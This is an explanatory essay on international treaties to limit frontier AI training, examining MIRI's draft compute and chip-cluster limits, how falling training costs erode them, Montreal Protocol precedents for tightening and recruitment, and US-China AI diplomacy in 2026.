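The best argument for restricting research is that a few people and a few discoveries may account for most of the progress. Gundlach's team traced most of the efficiency gain it studied to two changes, and in Gan's model a follower at first gets most of its progress from the leader. If both findings hold more widely, stopping research at a few leading groups would slow everyone, including states outside the agreement.

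Regulators would have to predict which research would lead to important discoveries. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a system for translation, so a regulator might well have approved it as research on a particular application. To avoid such mistakes, regulators would also have to restrict a lot of research that would never make training cheaper.

The restrictions would also hold back cheaper training and more efficient chips that would help hospitals, universities and small companies. The ban on better chips would keep even permitted AI more expensive to run. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities.

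Safety research could also suffer. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, including runs above the normal limit, but a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too, so researchers might have to ask permission for the work that would make it safe to end the halt. The exemptions could also become a loophole if officials granted them generously.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument depends on superintelligence being near and controllable by whoever builds it. A reader who doubts either condition has less reason to accept officials interviewing scientists about their work.

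Restrictions on research could help even if they are hard to verify. Barnett thinks some would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Even a ban that missed small groups could slow progress by ending open publication and large-scale testing. But it would fail badly if one member secretly continued its research while the others complied, since that member would gain methods nobody else had. The coalition would therefore be unwise to raise its compute limits based on a ban it couldn't verify.

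Other states would also have reason to resent the arrangement. The United States and China would hold the first vetoes, conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, after building their own lead with the kind of research they now wanted to ban. Scher and colleagues would offer member states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, a bargain similar to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state without the coalition's methods or reliable access to its models would have a reason to start its own research programme, just as unreliable American supplies of enriched uranium once made centrifuges more attractive. It could also hire experienced people whose research the ban had stopped.

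## Stricter limits or more members: how an agreement could respond

If a coalition can't stop training from getting cheaper, it can lower its compute limits or bring more states under them. Lower limits reduce what members may legally train but have no effect on states that haven't accepted them. A new member has to stop its large training runs, but adding members doesn't make the runs the treaty still permits any safer.

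### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has three limits on training and one on hardware:

| What the limit covers | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | the treaty prohibits the run |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | the treaty prohibits the run |
| Any training | 10^22 FLOP | inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
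| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | the owner must register the chips and keep them at a monitored site |

The treaty includes the limit of 10^23 FLOP because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty couldn't stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from improving the models much.

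Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit of 16 H100s if they were in the same building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters in their territory, move them to declared sites and report the type, number and location of the chips. They would update their reports every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell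 what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Why the limits are below today's best models

DeepSeek used about four times the proposed maximum compute to train R1. MIRI doesn't think models of that size were dangerous, but the dangerous level is unknown, so it compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake.

Its other main reason is delay. MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one to two years to come into effect, while training kept getting cheaper. At the threefold yearly rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 times as much compute today. At the tenfold rate, which applies to matching capabilities that some model already has, the same run would be equivalent to 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP today. A limit that looks very strict during negotiations could therefore allow quite advanced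 models by the time it applies.

MIRI wants to prevent only superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models, which it hopes are some way beyond the current frontier. It would accept higher limits if it knew how far beyond the frontier those models are. Someone who worries about unemployment might want to stop AI from improving at all. That goal is enough to justify a limit below the frontier.

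A reader commenting on MIRI's post expected governments to resist a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the European Union's threshold is 10^25 and a California law, SB 53, covers "frontier" models only above 10^26. Neither law bans training, so MIRI's proposal differs from them even more than the thresholds alone suggest. The reader thought politics had determined those thresholds more than safety had, and MIRI agreed that its own contribution was mostly the safety analysis. MIRI therefore has a reasonable case for caution but little evidence that 10^24 is the right number.

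### How low a limit inspectors could enforce

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

Another reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to train a superintelligence. One H100 can perform that much computation in about three days at 40 percent utilization, and no inspectorate could monitor every H100 closely enough to catch a three-day run. The reader concluded that governments should plan so that they never have to enforce a limit that low. Nobody has shown that 10^20 FLOP is enough, but efficiency gains would eventually create the same problem. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^20 after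 a little over eight years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after four years if it improves tenfold.

The limit on clusters would become unenforceable sooner. If members lowered the training limit threefold a year to keep up with better methods but left the cluster limit unchanged, the time 16 H100s need to reach the training limit would fall to a third each year. To keep the same protection, members would have to lower the cluster limit to a single H100 in about two and a half years. At the tenfold rate, they would have to do so in just over one year. If restrictions on research held the efficiency gain to 1.3-fold a year, the cluster limit would take more than ten years to fall that far.

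Stricter limits therefore can't be the only response for long, although the coalition may not have to lower its limit right away. In the earlier example, where a dangerous model initially takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP prevents legal runs from producing one for 5.7 years.

Members could also begin with what they can check. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which owners register clusters of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They compare this with the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. However, owners of smaller clusters would have time to hide them.

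### Changing the limits without a new treaty

The draft lets the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body, change the training limits or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China could each veto it.

This is fast, but it favours whichever member wants looser limits. If the two governments disagree, the old limit stays in force while the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

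The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better procedure for deadlocks. Members can tighten the timetable for any chemical already on its list. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new timetable binds every member, including any that voted against it, about six months after official notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

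Members have used this power to make the limits much stricter. The original protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower, because it takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly have a quick procedure for lowering a FLOP limit and a slower one for covering a new kind of AI that needs little compute.

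But the protocol's scientific reviews, held at least every four years, would be too infrequent for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years. Yearly reviews would be better. Advisers wanted the US limits on computer exports recalculated that often, although their government didn't keep to that schedule. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let other states outvote it on AI, either.

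The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold on its own unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. But the Commission must also keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could mean raising it as the largest training runs grow. A treaty against a fixed danger would have to forbid raising the threshold for that reason.

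Members could reduce the risk of deadlock by agreeing on the reductions in advance. For example, the training limit might fall threefold every year unless the United States and China both accepted another figure. If either country vetoed a change, the scheduled reductions would continue. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates worked much like this, since members didn't have to agree again before each cut. If efficiency gains slowed, the limit would fall further than necessary, but both governments would have a reason to correct it. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would fall too slowly and members would still need the emergency power.

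### When to relax the limits

Governments will also want to know how a halt could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, searched weapons and environmental treaties for a precedent and found none that defines when its purpose has been achieved and its restrictions can stop. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke judged possible conditions for raising an AI limit mainly by whether they would track the risk, and then by whether they would leave states enough freedom and whether members could verify them. An expiry date is easy to verify but isn't tied to safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more advanced models are safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's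 defences would track the risk best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This is a sensible way to start before experts agree, but it favours the states that want to resume, because they need only refuse the extension.

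A fixed limit also becomes looser during those five years, without members deciding to relax it. At the threefold rate, leaving the limit at 10^24 FLOP for that long would have the same effect as raising it 243-fold with today's methods. Finke recognises that AI would continue to improve under a fixed limit, but concentrates on when to raise it.

Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to resume development before the outsider overtook them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke wouldn't include a right to withdraw. Wider membership could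 therefore make an agreement more durable by removing the best excuse for leaving.

### What a new member adds and what it costs

The coalition can use export controls, sanctions, satellite images and spies against a state outside the agreement. When a state joins, the others also get its register of chips and the right to put inspectors in its data centres, and its domestic laws make a banned training run a crime.

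A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the number. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the draft, both are also expected to rely on their own intelligence agencies, which makes this weakness less serious but doesn't remove it.

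Adding members usually slows decisions. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by giving votes only to the Executive Council, which can invite other states to join its discussions. Each full member the Council admits adds another veto over any change to the limits, but a state with a large AI industry is unlikely to join without a veto.

New members may want other concessions. Taiwan is the most delicate case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and allows inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would allow the coalition to get inspections without settling Taiwan's status.

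A member that enforces the rules badly could be worse than an outsider, because the treaty would make it easier for that member to buy chips. Suppose a state with 200 H100s joins and imports 10,000 more for permitted uses. If 5 percent of the imports disappear, the country has 500 untracked chips, more than twice its original stock. A training run at the limit takes 160 H100s six months. A coalition would do better to inspect a new member's register before approving large sales.

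Even the Montreal Protocol had such problems. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although every member was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Scientists discovered the rise by measuring the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again a few years later. A secret training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere, so a coalition would have to find the chips or hear from someone involved.

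### What could persuade states to join

Under MIRI's draft, members could easily buy AI chips from each other but would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get, even for members, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could also withdraw this access and stop outsiders from using members' models.

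The Montreal Protocol combined similar trade rules with funding for developing countries. From 1990 its members stopped importing the listed chemicals from states outside the protocol, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them. States outside the protocol were exempt if they showed that they met the same limits. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which had ten more years to meet the limits. The fund started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and nearly every state has now ratified the protocol. According to Finke, no state has withdrawn.

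It's difficult to say how much the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and its fund each did to bring states in, because states faced both at once. The chemicals were also easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Chemical companies had developed substitutes they wanted to sell, and no country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. The protocol is good evidence that trade rules and payments can bring in states that have no strong reason to stay out, but much weaker evidence that they can bring in a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its future.

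Access to chips is also a weaker incentive for a state that can make its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, while it tries to build up its own production, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If Beijing is nevertheless willing to go without those chips, offering it more may not secure much cooperation. The offer would matter more to a country with no chip industry.

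Access to models could attract more states, because most want to use AI but can't afford to develop it. A coalition that had halted AI development could offer its existing models cheaply, but it would have to run them itself. A state that received the parameters could keep the model after leaving the agreement and train it further.

### Which response fits which threat

A coalition gains time only by dealing with whoever is closest to training a dangerous model. The table continues the earlier example, with the threefold efficiency gain and outsiders' compute growing 1.3-fold a year. All the figures are illustrative.

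| Who might train the model | Years until the run could start |
|---|---|
| A non-participant with 2,000 H100s | 2.7 |
| A non-participant with 200 H100s | 4.4 |
| A member training legally at 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 |
| A non-participant with 20 H100s | 6.1 |
| A member training legally, if the limit were 10^23 FLOP | 7.8 |

Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP first would still leave the coalition only 2.7 years, because the state with 2,000 H100s wouldn't be affected. Admitting that state would extend the time to 4.4 years, and also admitting the state with 200 H100s would extend it to 5.7. The legal limit would then determine how much time was left, so lowering it would help, but only up to 6.1 years, when the state with 20 H100s would be ready.

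If only a few capable states hold out, the coalition should concentrate on recruiting them. It can negotiate with each one separately and offer generous terms, because each state that joins removes a large amount of unmonitored compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while an agreement between the two countries would hold until the next developer caught up, probably after a couple of years. Under that estimate, China's membership is worth far more than any change in the American limit.

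An agreement needs a different approach when the holdouts are many and small. If fifty states have 200 H100s each, admitting one of them gains no time, and negotiating with each separately could take years. It would be quicker to publish standard terms that any state can accept, as the Montreal Protocol did, and refuse to sell chips to states that don't accept them. Barnett recommends that governments now limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres. This would work without any state signing an agreement, though it can't recover chips that small states already own.

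Small holdouts are most dangerous if they work together. Fifty states with 200 H100s each have 10,000 in total. If they trained one model across all their sites and lost half the computing power to slow connections, they could start in about two years instead of 4.4. The coalition would have to watch for such cooperation, and admitting even the few largest holdouts might make a joint project harder to organise.

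Stricter limits help most against private groups inside member states. Their governments have already joined, so adding members would only reduce the number of places these groups could move to. A lower cluster limit would require them to register smaller groups of chips, and police could search for unregistered ones. But stopping these groups depends mainly on law enforcement, since a group that ignores a limit of 16 H100s will also ignore a limit of eight. Governments would probably find more illegal clusters by checking sales records, interviewing data-centre technicians and protecting whistleblowers, all of which the draft provides for, than by lowering the limit again.

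### Why the order matters

The states a coalition most needs may become harder to attract over time. A government that joins gives up the models it could otherwise have trained, which is a small sacrifice when it is ten years away from an advanced capability. The state with 2,000 H100s in the example starts 2.7 years away, and two years later it is only about eight months away. In return for joining, it can then ask for a seat on the Executive Council, money, or permission to keep what it has built.

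The coalition's offer of access to its best permitted model loses value over the same period. Suppose that model took 10^26 FLOP to train. At the tenfold rate for matching existing models, the state could train an equally good one after about ten months, so access would save it less than a year.

Barnett argues that a treaty today could start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. But if AI development spreads to more countries, a treaty will have to satisfy more governments, and they may not follow either power.

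None of this proves that a state will always demand more to join as time passes. As dangerous capabilities come closer, governments may have better evidence of the danger and become more willing to stop. Pressure on a holdout might also increase. The nuclear record is mixed: India and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. Still, a coalition that delayed its offer would be relying on the holdout to become more willing to join, while efficiency gains would strengthen the holdout's bargaining position every month.

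For the same reason, it may be better to admit capable states before tightening the limits. A government may accept a treaty that stops only its largest training runs but refuse one that also covers its university clusters. The Montreal Protocol attracted its early members by requiring only modest cuts, and its voting rule let them deepen those cuts later. Governments that remember this might be wary of signing an AI treaty whose terms could change so much. If the treaty included a schedule for lowering the limits, they would at least know in advance what they were accepting.

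Members shouldn't wait for other states to join before setting up chip registers and export controls, because chips are hard to recover once they have spread. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, which would let governments act before they were ready to accept a halt.

### What governments agreed and discussed in 2026

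Most governments can take part in discussions at the United Nations, whose scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report described the difficulty any limit faces, which is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that AI is advancing faster than governments can adapt.

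A week later the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), participants called for inclusive global governance, wider access to AI and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. These broad aims wouldn't restrict anyone's training runs, but the demand for access shows what many states would want in return for joining an agreement that restricted training.

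The United States and China made more specific commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, besides setting up their dialogue on AI risks and benefits. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both commitments might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but neither limits training or gives inspectors access to a data centre. They fit the first stage that Scher and colleagues describe, in which governments build trust.

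The two presidents also disagreed publicly about going further. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal doesn't mean China would accept inspections, which would be much harder to agree to.

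Three days before that summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. This makes it harder for China to train large models, but chip restrictions encourage a state to join an agreement only if joining would end them. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that Washington sees the restrictions as a way to stay ahead rather than something to trade for limits on training. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
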